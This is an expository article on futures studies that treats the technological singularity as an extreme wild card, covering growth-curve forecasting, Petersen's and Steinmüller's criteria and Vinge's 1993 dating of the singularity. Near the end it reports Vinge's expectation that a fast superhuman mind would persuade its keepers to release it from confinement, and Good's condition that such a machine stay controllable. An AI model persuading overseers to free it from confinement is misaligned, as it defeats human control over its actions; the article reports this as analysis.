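# The technological singularity as a wild card in futures studies, and the dates forecast for it

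## Wild cards, the singularity and three kinds of growth curve

In futures studies, a wild card is a future event that people judge unlikely but that would have a very large effect. The technological singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of the future fail. Some futurists consider it the most extreme wild card. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published years in which they expected it, and several researchers have computed dates from the history of population and economic growth. Such forecasts are hard to reconcile with calling the singularity a wild card, since an event expected in a particular year hardly seems unlikely.

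The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using the Future* (2025) describes futures studies as the systematic and interdisciplinary exploration of possible, probable and preferred futures. Practitioners follow trends, which are directions of change that strengthen or weaken over time. They also write scenarios, which are competing pictures of how things might plausibly turn out. A common method is to cross two important uncertainties in a two-by-two grid and write a story for each cell. Planners use these stories to consider what to do today, not as predictions.

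Futurists keep a separate category for surprises because their ordinary methods, trends and scenarios, tend to leave them out. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) describe a trend as "more of the same", so it extends the present and misses the great shifts. They cite the American strategist Herman Kahn's saying that a future without surprises would be the biggest surprise of all. Scenarios can miss the shifts too. The preface to Tan and Hoo's *Thinking about the Future* (2008), a volume from Singapore's National Security Coordination Secretariat, reports that the country's government had used scenario planning for about 15 years and that it had not helped them anticipate the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003.

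### What counts as a wild card

Wild cards got their name and first definition in 1992, in a joint study by the Copenhagen Institute, BIPE Conseil in France and the Institute for the Future in the United States. Writing with companies in mind, the institutes defined a wild card as a future development or event with a relatively low probability of occurring "but a likely high impact on the conduct of business" (quoted by the German futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller in his chapter of Tan and Hoo).

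John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation, widened this from business to whole societies. In his definition, which Steinmüller also quotes, a wild card is an event of low probability and high impact that is so large, or arrives so fast, that social systems cannot respond to it effectively. The change of scope brought in a new test. Under the 1992 wording only the size of the effect matters; under Petersen's, the effect has to outrun the institutions that would normally absorb it. *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from Petersen's book *Out of the Blue*, gives a case that fails the test. Large numbers of American women entered the workforce in the 1950s, which was unexpected and had great consequences for families and economies, but it happened gradually enough for society to rearrange itself, so it was no wild card. (The article also lists four characteristics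 of wild cards, among them global scope and rapid movement.)

Futurists do not apply the test of speed consistently. Petersen, writing before September 2001, thought that the twentieth century had produced few wild cards and that the last was probably the crash of 1929, with the Depression that followed. The Copenhagen Institute also says a wild card should happen fairly quickly and with little warning, but its list of past examples includes the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the discovery of penicillin, a drug that took more than a decade to get from Alexander Fleming's laboratory to most patients. Steinmüller explicitly allows for such cases, saying that some wild cards, including scientific breakthroughs, have a gestation time and take effect over the medium or long term.

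"Low probability" also means little without a period of time attached. An event with a 1% chance of happening in any given year has about a 10% chance of happening over a decade and about 63% over a century, so whether it counts as unlikely depends on the planning horizon. The Copenhagen Institute says that pandemics, financial meltdowns and asteroid impacts will almost certainly happen again, but that nobody can say whether next year or next century. It also points out that any particular wild card is unlikely within ten years, but that at least one is very likely. If a planner lists 50 independent events, each with a 3% chance of happening in the coming decade, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. The institute therefore advises organisations to use wild cards to test how robust a strategy is, rather than try to predict them.

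For most wild cards, though, nobody has a figure like 3%. Steinmüller settles for a rough judgement that the event is improbable but not impossible. He reports an objection from the Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen, who finds the label "low probability" misleading because even the future that people think likely may be rather unlikely. Steinmüller grants that objective estimates cannot be made, but he keeps the label because the category is meant for surprises, and an event that people had thought probable would not surprise them. This reply is sensible, but if the probability that counts is the one people perceive, an event can stop being a wild card simply because opinion has changed.

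### Weak signals and black swans

A weak signal, which is easy to confuse with a wild card, is an early, incomplete sign that a new trend or a wild card may be coming. The idea comes from business strategy. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, written in 1975 after the Arab oil embargo, Ansoff discussed firms that events had caught unprepared and noted that such surprises had overtaken companies one by one since the early 1950s. *Weak signals*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, adds that a weak signal surprises the person who interprets it, challenges existing assumptions and points to something that still needs time to mature, which makes it easy to overlook.

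A weak signal differs from a wild card as a symptom differs from an illness. Steinmüller, writing in 2008, says one event can be both. His example is the American sub-prime mortgage crisis, which was a shock in itself and also a strong hint of a possible upheaval in the whole global financial system. He adds that before a wild card occurs, a small group may already be discussing it while the general public, managers and politicians do not take it seriously.

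In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb gives a "black swan" event three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. Wild cards also have a high impact, but according to the Copenhagen Institute, people can imagine them beforehand, even if they prepare for them badly, whereas a black swan seems unimaginable until it occurs. Futurists can therefore list possible wild cards, and several have done so, but they cannot list future black swans, because listing an event means someone has already imagined it.

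### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it has no value, and it grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. The mathematicians Ulam and von Neumann applied the word to history. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article published the year after his friend's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

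Ulam's sentence, though later famous, mentions no thinking machine and no date. It is also not entirely clear whose phrase it was, since Ulam says only that "one conversation centered on" the subject. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, takes it as a paraphrase of von Neumann, which is now the usual attribution. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point where a function has no limit, not even infinity. Ulam doesn't say whether he meant it in that sense.

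The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity in 1965. In a passage Vinge quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

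Good's argument establishes that machines would keep improving, but not by how much or how quickly. Suppose the first machine improves on human designers' work by 50%, its successor adds 25%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every generation designs a better one, as he requires, but the total never reaches 2.4 times the starting level. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this, and a fast one also requires that the generations follow each other more and more quickly. Vinge makes the second assumption explicit. He sees no reason why progress would not bring still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Later writers mostly use "intelligence explosion" with this assumption included, to mean a process in which machines design better machines, each generation arriving faster than the last.

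Vinge then used von Neumann's term, "singularity", for the process Good had described. He remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

As a result the one word now covers three claims, and people who argue about the singularity often slide between them.

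- Ever faster change is a claim about rates. Anyone with good historical data can test it, and it could be true in a world without a single intelligent machine.
- Self-improving intelligence is a claim about a cause. It could be true and still lead to slow change, if each improvement were harder to find than the last.
- A limit to prediction is a claim about what forecasters can know. It could be true for reasons that have nothing to do with computers.

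Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A chart of falling computing costs supports the claim about rates. It bears on self-improvement only with a further premise about what cheap computing makes possible, and it hardly bears on the limits of prediction. Vinge describes how some of the claims could hold without the others. Without superhuman intelligence, he writes, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

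The limit to prediction also sets the singularity apart from the standard examples in foresight work. The Copenhagen Institute treats the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as a trigger event. Nobody could have predicted the assassination, but tensions in Europe already made a major war very likely, so the war was less surprising than the event that triggered it. By contrast, people who forecast a date for the singularity claim to know roughly when it will come but, at least in Vinge's version, deny that anyone can know what will follow.

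### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Forecasters get many of the dates for the singularity by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Three families of curve recur, and they produce very different forecasts.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The quantity grows in proportion to its own size, at a fixed rate r:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where the doubling time T is about 0.69/r

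A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century and about a million after two. The curve never becomes infinite at any date, and no year on it is special, since observers at year 100 and year 200 both see a flat past and a steep future. So the mathematics of what Vinge calls "an exponential runaway" does not by itself give a date. A forecaster with an exponential trend has to add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and ask when the trend will cross it. If the true threshold is a thousand times higher than assumed, the crossing comes about ten doubling times later.

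Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks, and shrinks fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a definite date. In the simplest case the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the size of the quantity, so that doubling the quantity also doubles the percentage by which it grows each year:

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

Here C is a constant and t* is the date at which the denominator reaches zero, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An example is x = 100/(100 − t), with t in years. At t = 0, x is 1 and is growing at 1% a year. It reaches 2 at t = 50, 4 at t = 75 and 8 at t = 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. The value is 100 at t = 99 and 1,000 at t = 99.9, and the formula has no value at t = 100. At t = 101 it gives −100, which is meaningless for a population or an economy. No physical quantity becomes infinite,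 so even a hyperbolic law that fits the past perfectly must fail before t*.

The curve resembles Good's process with Vinge's addition if each generation of machines takes half as long to build as the one before. But shrinking intervals alone do not guarantee that a curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 16.7, then 12.5, following the pattern 50/1, 50/2, 50/3, 50/4, they keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

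The date is also sensitive to the exact form of the growth law. In the example above, the yearly increase is proportional to x². If it were proportional to x^1.1, with the same 1% growth at the start, the singularity would still occur in finite time, but in year 1,000 instead of year 100.

Logistic growth, whose graph is the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K. The growth rate falls as the quantity uses up the room beneath the ceiling:

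x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Bacteria in a dish follow roughly this course, and so do many products as they spread through a market. Early on, x is tiny compared with K, so the brake has almost no effect and the curve stays close to the exponential. With a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 31 after five doubling times, 3% below the exponential's 32. After ten, it reaches 506, about half the exponential's 1,024. The table adds a second logistic curve with a ceiling ten times as high. All three curves start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, and time is measured in initial doubling times.

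| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

A forecaster who measures the quantity to within 5% at the fifth doubling cannot tell the three columns apart. Ten doubling times later, the highest value is more than 30 times the lowest. Comparing growth rates instead of levels helps little, because at the fifth doubling the rate on the lower S-curve has fallen by only about 3%, well within the noise of most historical series. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 postpones the halfway point by only a little over three doublings.

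The same problem affects the choice between an exponential and a hyperbola. After 20 years, the hyperbola 100/(100 − t), with t in years, has reached 1.25, while steady exponential growth from 1 at 1% a year has reached 1.22. After 99 years the values are 100 and 2.7. A longer record helps here, since several successive doublings, each shorter than the last, would count against a plain exponential. But no record of past growth, however long, can show a ceiling that has not yet begun to slow growth. To predict one, a forecaster has to know what the process consumes, how much of that is left, and what happens to the growth rate as it runs out.

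## The foresight view: the singularity as the most extreme wild card

Foresight practitioners can work with the singularity without deciding which growth curve is right. A wild card only has to be possible and to have large consequences, so practitioners focus on how the event would affect a plan, whatever year it came. The case for ranking the singularity above all other wild cards rests on criteria that John Petersen and Karlheinz Steinmüller developed, and it is stronger on some of them than on others.

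### Petersen's four characteristics

In *Wild Cards*, Petersen gives wild cards four characteristics. They are global in scope and directly affect the human condition; they are potentially disruptive, for better or worse; no single institution, group or individual can control them; and they move rapidly.

The singularity easily meets the test of scope. A superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, would affect every activity that depends on intelligence, including science, government and war. If it were software, its owners could run copies wherever there were enough computers. People would no longer be the most capable thinkers on Earth, which would directly affect the human condition.

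Petersen allows that a disruptive event can be both good and bad. His example is a collapse in sperm counts, which would relieve pressure on natural resources but do harm if fertility dropped sharply in one part of the population. The singularity has a wider range of possible outcomes. Good's ultraintelligent machine could serve people, or they could be unable to control it. Because the same technical event could lead to either outcome, a planner who learned that it had happened would still not know which to expect.

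It is harder to say whether the singularity passes the test of control, because companies or governments would build an ultraintelligent machine on purpose, whereas nobody sets an asteroid on its course. *Surprising Scenarios* (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018) separates planned events, such as technological breakthroughs, from unplanned ones, such as natural disasters. It notes that planned events do not surprise the people who planned them but often have unplanned consequences. The singularity would be a planned event of this kind. But as long as several laboratories could build the machine, no single institution controls whether it happens, because a laboratory that decides against building it may be unable to stop its competitors. Whether anyone could control the machine afterwards depends on whether it is docile, which Good made a condition of his argument.

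The term "wild card" best fits a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superintelligence takes hours to months, too fast for any parliament to pass a law in time. A soft takeoff takes years, and one spread over 15 or 20 years might be too gradual to pass Petersen's test, as American women's entry into the workforce was.

Petersen lists artificial intelligence among the trends and scientific endeavours that could trigger a wild card, along with water scarcity, nanotechnology and contact with extraterrestrial life. He separately names three wild cards worth considering: an energy revolution, a global epidemic and a rapid transition in Africa. He describes computers and robots that narrow the gap with people as they gain more attributes of sentient beings, whereas the singularity would begin only once machines had surpassed people.

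Petersen's article also says that each era, from single-celled life to the age of enlightenment and industry, has lasted about a tenth as long as the one before. He gives the latest era 500 years and thinks the world is now leaving it. On this pattern, the next era would last 50 years, the one after that 5 years, and the one after that six months. All future eras together would last 500/9, or about 56 years, so counting from the book's publication in 2000, they would end in the mid-2050s. Petersen does not draw this conclusion or offer any date, and the rule is too rough to support one. But his picture of accelerating change is evidently close to that of the people who do forecast dates for the singularity.

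### The Arlington Impact Index

Petersen also devised the Arlington Impact Index to rank wild cards. According to Hauptman and Steinmüller, experts can score each of seven factors. The table lists the factors and compares a severe pandemic with a singularity that follows a hard takeoff. The comparison is only illustrative and uses words instead of scores.

| Factor | What the experts judge | Severe pandemic | Singularity, hard takeoff |
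|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Near, medium or far future | Possible in any year | Disputed |
| Reach | Local, regional, national or global | Global | Global |
| Vulnerability | How exposed people and systems are | High, but uneven | High almost everywhere |
| Certainty of outcome | How well anyone can foresee the result | Fair, from past pandemics | Very low |
| Opposition | From strong opposition to strong support | Almost universal opposition | Divided |
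| Rate of change | Days, months, years or decades | Weeks to months | Hours to months |
| Power | How close the change comes to a person's essential being | Life and health | Possibly everything |

The singularity stands out most on certainty of outcome, where greater uncertainty counts as greater impact. This makes sense for planners, who find it hard to prepare for an event when they can't tell what it will bring. But it also lets a vaguely described event outscore a well-studied one, and part of the singularity's high rank would come from how little anyone can say about it. The seven factors do not include probability. Hauptman and Steinmüller regard the list as open to change, and mention RACE2050, an EU transport project in which experts rated wild cards for likelihood as well as for their effect on different parts of the industry.

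### Steinmüller's types and life cycle

In his chapter of Tan and Hoo, Steinmüller sorts wild cards by topic, reach, plausibility and time scale. The singularity's topic is technological. He gives a closely related example of a technological wild card, robots that become self-conscious, though a machine might have consciousness without superior intelligence, or the reverse. The singularity's reach is global, like that of an asteroid impact.

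Under plausibility, Steinmüller distinguishes between unlikely events that are easy to believe in and those that go against intuition and common sense without being impossible, a distinction missing from Petersen's criteria. Most natural disasters are of the first kind because they fit people's view of the world. Steinmüller thinks it may be worth including even events that seem impossible, since what counts as possible depends on what people know at the time. For decades after Good's article, a machine that could outthink its designers probably went against common sense. A planning team might well have rejected it because it sounded strange, without estimating how likely it was.

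In terms of time scale, a singularity with a hard takeoff would belong with both the disasters that take effect at once and the breakthroughs that take time to develop, because decades of research would lead to effects within months.

He also gives wild cards a life cycle of three stages.

- **Latency.** The wild card grows unnoticed, out of a trend or out of human plans. It may give off weak signals, but people miss them among all the others or do not want to hear them.
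- **Eruption.** The event happens and everybody asks how it could, and who is to blame. After an industrial disaster there is often a short period of denial, then hasty measures that are mainly for show. Panic, hype and conspiracy theories are common.
- **Normalisation.** Further shocks spread through the system, but the response improves and people get used to the new situation. Most share prices move back towards their earlier values, and a standard explanation of the event wins general acceptance.

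The singularity fits the first two stages well enough. A small circle of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers discussed it for decades while few politicians took notice, which is how Steinmüller describes latency. The pattern breaks down at normalisation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded once, and people then had years to absorb what had happened. In an intelligence explosion, the shocks would keep coming at ever shorter intervals, so people would still be adjusting to one generation of machines when the next arrived. Normalisation could begin only if improvement slowed, as it does on an S-curve.

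### Why the singularity would be the limiting case

Steinmüller thinks the usual definition of wild cards, low probability and high impact, misses a central point. Wild cards shock people because they do not fit the frame of reference through which people understand the world, and they force that frame to change. He points to new words that came from such events, including "stagflation" and "super-terrorism". Chernobyl, he writes, changed how most people thought about the supposedly peaceful use of the atom. After a wild card, people are even tempted to rewrite the past by searching earlier events for the trends and signals that led up to it.

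Planners could still write scenarios after Chernobyl, though. The accident disrupted the construction of nuclear power plants, so planners had to replace their old projections, perhaps with one scenario that used more coal and another that used safer reactors. The new scenarios still involved governments, companies and voters, whose motives planners could understand.

To write a scenario, planners have to work out what the important actors would do in given circumstances. After the singularity, the most important actors would be machines more intelligent than the planners, and anyone able to work out in detail what they would invent or decide would have to be about as intelligent as they were. Human planners could still draw the usual two-by-two grid, but they would not know what to write in its cells, or even which two uncertainties to cross. Other wild cards disturb a scenario, but this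 one would remove the basis for writing scenarios, which makes it the limiting case of Steinmüller's point. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) gives a similar idea as one reason for the name "singularity", saying that what comes after it is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances".

The same difficulty undermines Petersen's method for avoiding surprise. In his chapter of Tan and Hoo, he argues that people are limited by their mental images of the future, so they should build a range of plausible futures broad enough to include the one that happens. He doubts that rule-based prediction by computer will ever work, so "it is the individual mind that must make sense of the situation". But people could hardly imagine a wide enough range of futures if machines had surpassed the human mind.

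Calling the singularity the most extreme wild card is a claim about what planners can foresee, not about how destructive it would be. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would do at least as much harm as any machine, but its aftermath would be easy to describe.

The argument can also be overstated, because a future that is less knowable is not necessarily unknowable. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win, because the beginner knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. Similarly, planners who knew the machines' goals, or who controlled them, could say something about the general direction of events. They could also assume that the machines would obey the laws of physics and need energy.

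Ordinary foresight methods are easier to apply to the period before the singularity. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the development of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, the degree of international competition and the quality of safety measures. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, giving more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts to rate the impact and likelihood of each condition. To build scenarios, they paired the conditions and discarded pairs that contradicted each other. The experts were less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent than about one with many. The study covers how advanced AI might arrive and how people might govern it, so it supports a narrower version of the limiting-case argument, in which scenario writing works for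 the approach to the singularity but fails, at least in detail, for what comes after.

### What planners can do with the card

Planners can learn from a wild card without describing the world that would follow it. According to Steinmüller, futurists first used wild cards to test whether a scenario would survive a shock that its writers had neglected. Wild cards can also expose weak points in the scenario's assumptions and counteract wishful thinking or a fixation on catastrophe. He recommends giving priority to cards that would undermine the scenario, but also looking for unusual opportunities.

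He divides wild card management into five steps: bounding, identification, evaluation, strategy building and implementation. Suppose a public pension fund applies them to the singularity.

1. **Bounding.** The trustees set the scope of the exercise. Some members are 25 years old and will retire in about 40 years, so the trustees ask what could stop the fund from paying pensions until then.
2. **Identification.** They choose a set of wild cards. Steinmüller warns against using only three or four, since each would then get too much attention, so they pick a dozen. One is the singularity, and another is a complete halt in the progress of computing.
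3. **Evaluation.** They consider what would make the event more or less likely and what it would do to the fund. Say the fund gets 60% of its income from contributions on wages and 40% from investments. If machines took over so much work that the members' total wages halved, the fund would lose 30% of its income, and its investment income would have to rise by 75% to make up the loss.
4. **Strategy building.** Steinmüller suggests asking whether one can prevent the event, benefit from it or soften its impact, and whether any weak signals foreshadow it. The trustees can't prevent the singularity. They can hold shares in many industries, so that the fund gains if profits rise as wages fall, and they can ask the government for the power to change contribution rules quickly. As signals, they choose the share of national income that goes to wages and the amount of AI research that machines carry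 out by themselves.
5. **Implementation.** They make one official responsible for watching these signals and agree in advance on the levels at which the board must meet.

The exercise is useful even if the singularity never happens, because the fund's dependence on wages would be a weakness in any long period of automation. But the calculation in the third step assumes that money, shares and pensions will still mean roughly what they do now. That is reasonable for the years before a singularity and for a mild one. If, in Vinge's words, "a new reality rules", the trustees have no grounds for the assumption. The five steps help the trustees prepare for large changes before the singularity but don't give them a plan for the world after it.

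Planners also have to be careful with the list of signals. Van Rij's *Use of Horizon scanning and wild cards in Foresight* (2011) describes a method that starts with a "primary signal", usually an article or video that describes the wild card fairly fully. The scanner uses it to work out what else should be observable if the wild card is on its way, then records supporting signals, opposing signals and expected signals that never appear. Van Rij, who worked for the Dutch government's advisory council on science and technology, also wants scanners to ask who is promoting a wild card and why, because some are what he calls "lobby cards", which people put forward to get funding.

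One of Van Rij's own examples, cheap nuclear fusion at low temperatures, shows why the precautions matter. The Italian inventor Andrea Rossi claimed to have achieved it. Van Rij collected encouraging signals, including military interest, support from a Nobel laureate in physics and Rossi's public demonstrations, and wrote in his slides that recent developments pointed to clean fusion within the coming decade. Almost 15 years later, no such reactor supplies anyone with power. People who forecast the singularity can also point to many encouraging signs, and some of those who draw attention to these signs sell AI or raise money to make it safe. Their financial interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to record missing signals as carefully as encouraging ones.

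### How foresight programmes have listed it

The largest effort to collect wild cards was probably iKNOW, which the European Union funded from 2008 to 2011. The applicants complained, in their project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, that most futurists used wild cards to wake up their audiences and then did not follow through, because little in the analysis was formalised or reproducible. The project's *iKnow ERA Toolkit* (2011) lists researchers at Manchester first among the partners, who also included Steinmüller and the Finland Futures Research Centre.

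Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the iKNOW team collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals and chose 60 of each for closer study. Experts rated on a scale of one to five how much priority policymakers should give each wild card, in the next ten years and later, and how strongly it would affect eight domains, including security, the economy and the environment. They also judged decision-makers' preparedness, which they generally thought was very low, and in many cases non-existent, even for wild cards they considered very important.

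Hauptman and Steinmüller reproduce seven of the wild cards, chosen for their science-fiction flavour. They include an invisibility spray sold in high-street shops, implants that transfer knowledge directly to the brain and a pathogen that destroys the algae the world depends on for fuel. None of the seven involves machines that become more intelligent than people. Steinmüller and Angela Steinmüller published an earlier German catalogue, also called *Wild Cards*, in 2004, and none of its entry titles mentions the singularity either. Its section on innovation has entries on robots as friends and on the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. So the Steinmüllers counted a halt in the growth of computing power as a surprise. Whether an event is a wild card depends on what people expect, and someone who takes the growth of computing for granted will be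 more surprised when it stops.

More recent writers in the field tend to treat the singularity as a subject for research. Kristóf's review for the 50th anniversary of the World Futures Studies Federation, *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies* (2024), lists artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the singularity among the topics he expects futurists to study, alongside sustainability and the collapse of societies. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but Kristóf uses the term loosely enough to write of "current AGI techniques". He describes the singularity as a hypothetical future in which AGI and related technologies pass beyond human understanding "at an inevitable critical juncture", though "inevitable" is hard to reconcile with a wild card's low probability.

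Wild cards have meanwhile become a standard part of the field. They are absent from the 1978 and 1997 lists of methods that Hines (2025) reproduces in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, but they appear in all four of the more recent lists. Hines would remove them because he considers a wild card "a concept, not a method". His objection resembles the complaint of the iKNOW applicants, since planners can learn from a concept what to look for but must still work out what to do about it.

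The phrase "ultimate wild card" has no established author. Petersen does not use it in his article, nor does Steinmüller in his chapter. Hauptman and Steinmüller come close when they call wild cards "the ultimate challenge" to business-as-usual scenarios, but they mean wild cards in general.

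## Vinge's view: an event beyond prediction, expected between 2005 and 2030

Vernor Vinge gave the singularity a date, though planners can treat it as a wild card without one. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He later recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*.

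In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He came to this view partly through writing novels. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he said, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. The passage gives no year, but Vinge was more definite in March 1993, when he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

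### The steps of the 1993 argument

Vinge begins by claiming that technology will soon produce entities with greater than human intelligence. He lists four ways this might happen.

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Links between people and computers become so close that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
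4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge is also more confident because there are four routes. If each had, say, a 30% chance of success by some date, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. But he notes that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three could only succeed or fail together, the chance would drop to 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%.

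Vinge did not assume AI would come first. He called the work on networks and close interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier route than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and he thought the growth of the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. Comparing his forecast with progress in AI alone therefore tests only one of the four routes.

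Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries out every solution in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to people. The analogy makes rapid progress plausible but gives no rate, because we can't infer the size of the next change from the size of the last.

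Vinge also thought that nobody could halt progress toward the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. His dates therefore do not allow for deliberate delay.

Vinge separates two kinds of superhuman mind to explain why people's models would fail. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would have more than 2,700 years to think for each day that passed for its keepers, and Vinge expected it to persuade them to release it from any confinement. People could still roughly understand what such a mind wanted. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. People who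 faced a strongly superhuman mind would be in the dog's position. He concedes that strong superhumanity is hard to describe precisely, so this part of the case rests on analogy too.

### How Vinge can date an event whose consequences he calls unknowable

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. When people repeat a forecast of "within thirty years", the deadline moves later each time, so Vinge named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His range ends seven years after 2023, when the thirty years in his abstract would have ended. He attached no probability to the range.

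Vinge's comparison with a black hole helps to explain why he can date the arrival of superhuman intelligence but not describe what follows. Physicists can calculate how long a falling probe will take, by its own clock, to reach the edge of a black hole, although they will never receive a signal from inside. Similarly, ordinary models can cover the human engineers, chip factories and research budgets that the arrival of superhuman intelligence depends on, but nobody can model the minds whose decisions would shape the consequences.

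Vinge's position is weaker than the physicists', though, because they have a law that governs the whole fall, while he had a trend for hardware and nothing comparable for software. He expected the decisive moment to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters. So he predicted only the quarter-century in which it would happen. He also predicted that the idea would become commonplace as the event approached, but that the event might "still be a great surprise" when it came.

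Vinge was less strict about the date in *Singular Visionary*, a 1990s interview in Wired. When the interviewer offered him an imaginary return ticket to any time, he chose fifty years into the future. By then, he said, the singularity would have happened, or people would probably be able to see in detail why it could not. That would be in the 2040s, well after 2030.

### The brain estimates behind the window

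Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. He thought it probably foolish to expect machines of human intelligence before computers were as powerful as the human brain, but nobody knew how much computing a brain does.

Vinge describes a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

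Vinge did not convert these gaps into dates. The following reconstruction does so by assuming a constant doubling time T for the power of the largest computers. Closing a gap of n orders of magnitude takes

years = T · log₂(10^n) ≈ 3.32 · n · T

With a doubling time of 18 months, each tenfold increase takes about five years, so the optimists' gap would close in about 15 years and the pessimists' in about 50.

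| Assumed doubling time | Gap of three orders closes | Gap of ten orders closes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2002 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2007 | 2042 |
| 24 months | 2012 | 2058 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, Vinge's limits of 2005 and 2030 correspond to gaps between hardware and the brain of about 2.6 and 7.6 orders of magnitude. His window is close to the majority's range of 2002 to 2032 and excludes the pessimists' largest gap, which would take until 2042 to close at that rate. Vinge did not expect hardware to keep improving for that long. He wrote that if brains were that powerful, people might never see a singularity, because hardware would stop improving long before it caught up.

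The reconstruction also shows how much depended on neuroscience. The seven orders of magnitude between the optimists and the pessimists amount to 35 years of hardware progress, which is longer than Vinge's window. He also left little time for programming, although he expected so many false starts with the software that self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain only in 2032, the late end of Moravec's range, such machines would miss the window even without that delay.

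### Signs of its approach, and how it might fail

Vinge listed signs he expected before the singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until they caused the true technological unemployment that people had long predicted. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem ordinary. He thought his new ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture and now took about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Artists in other fields would have the same trouble imagining the future that science-fiction writers already had.

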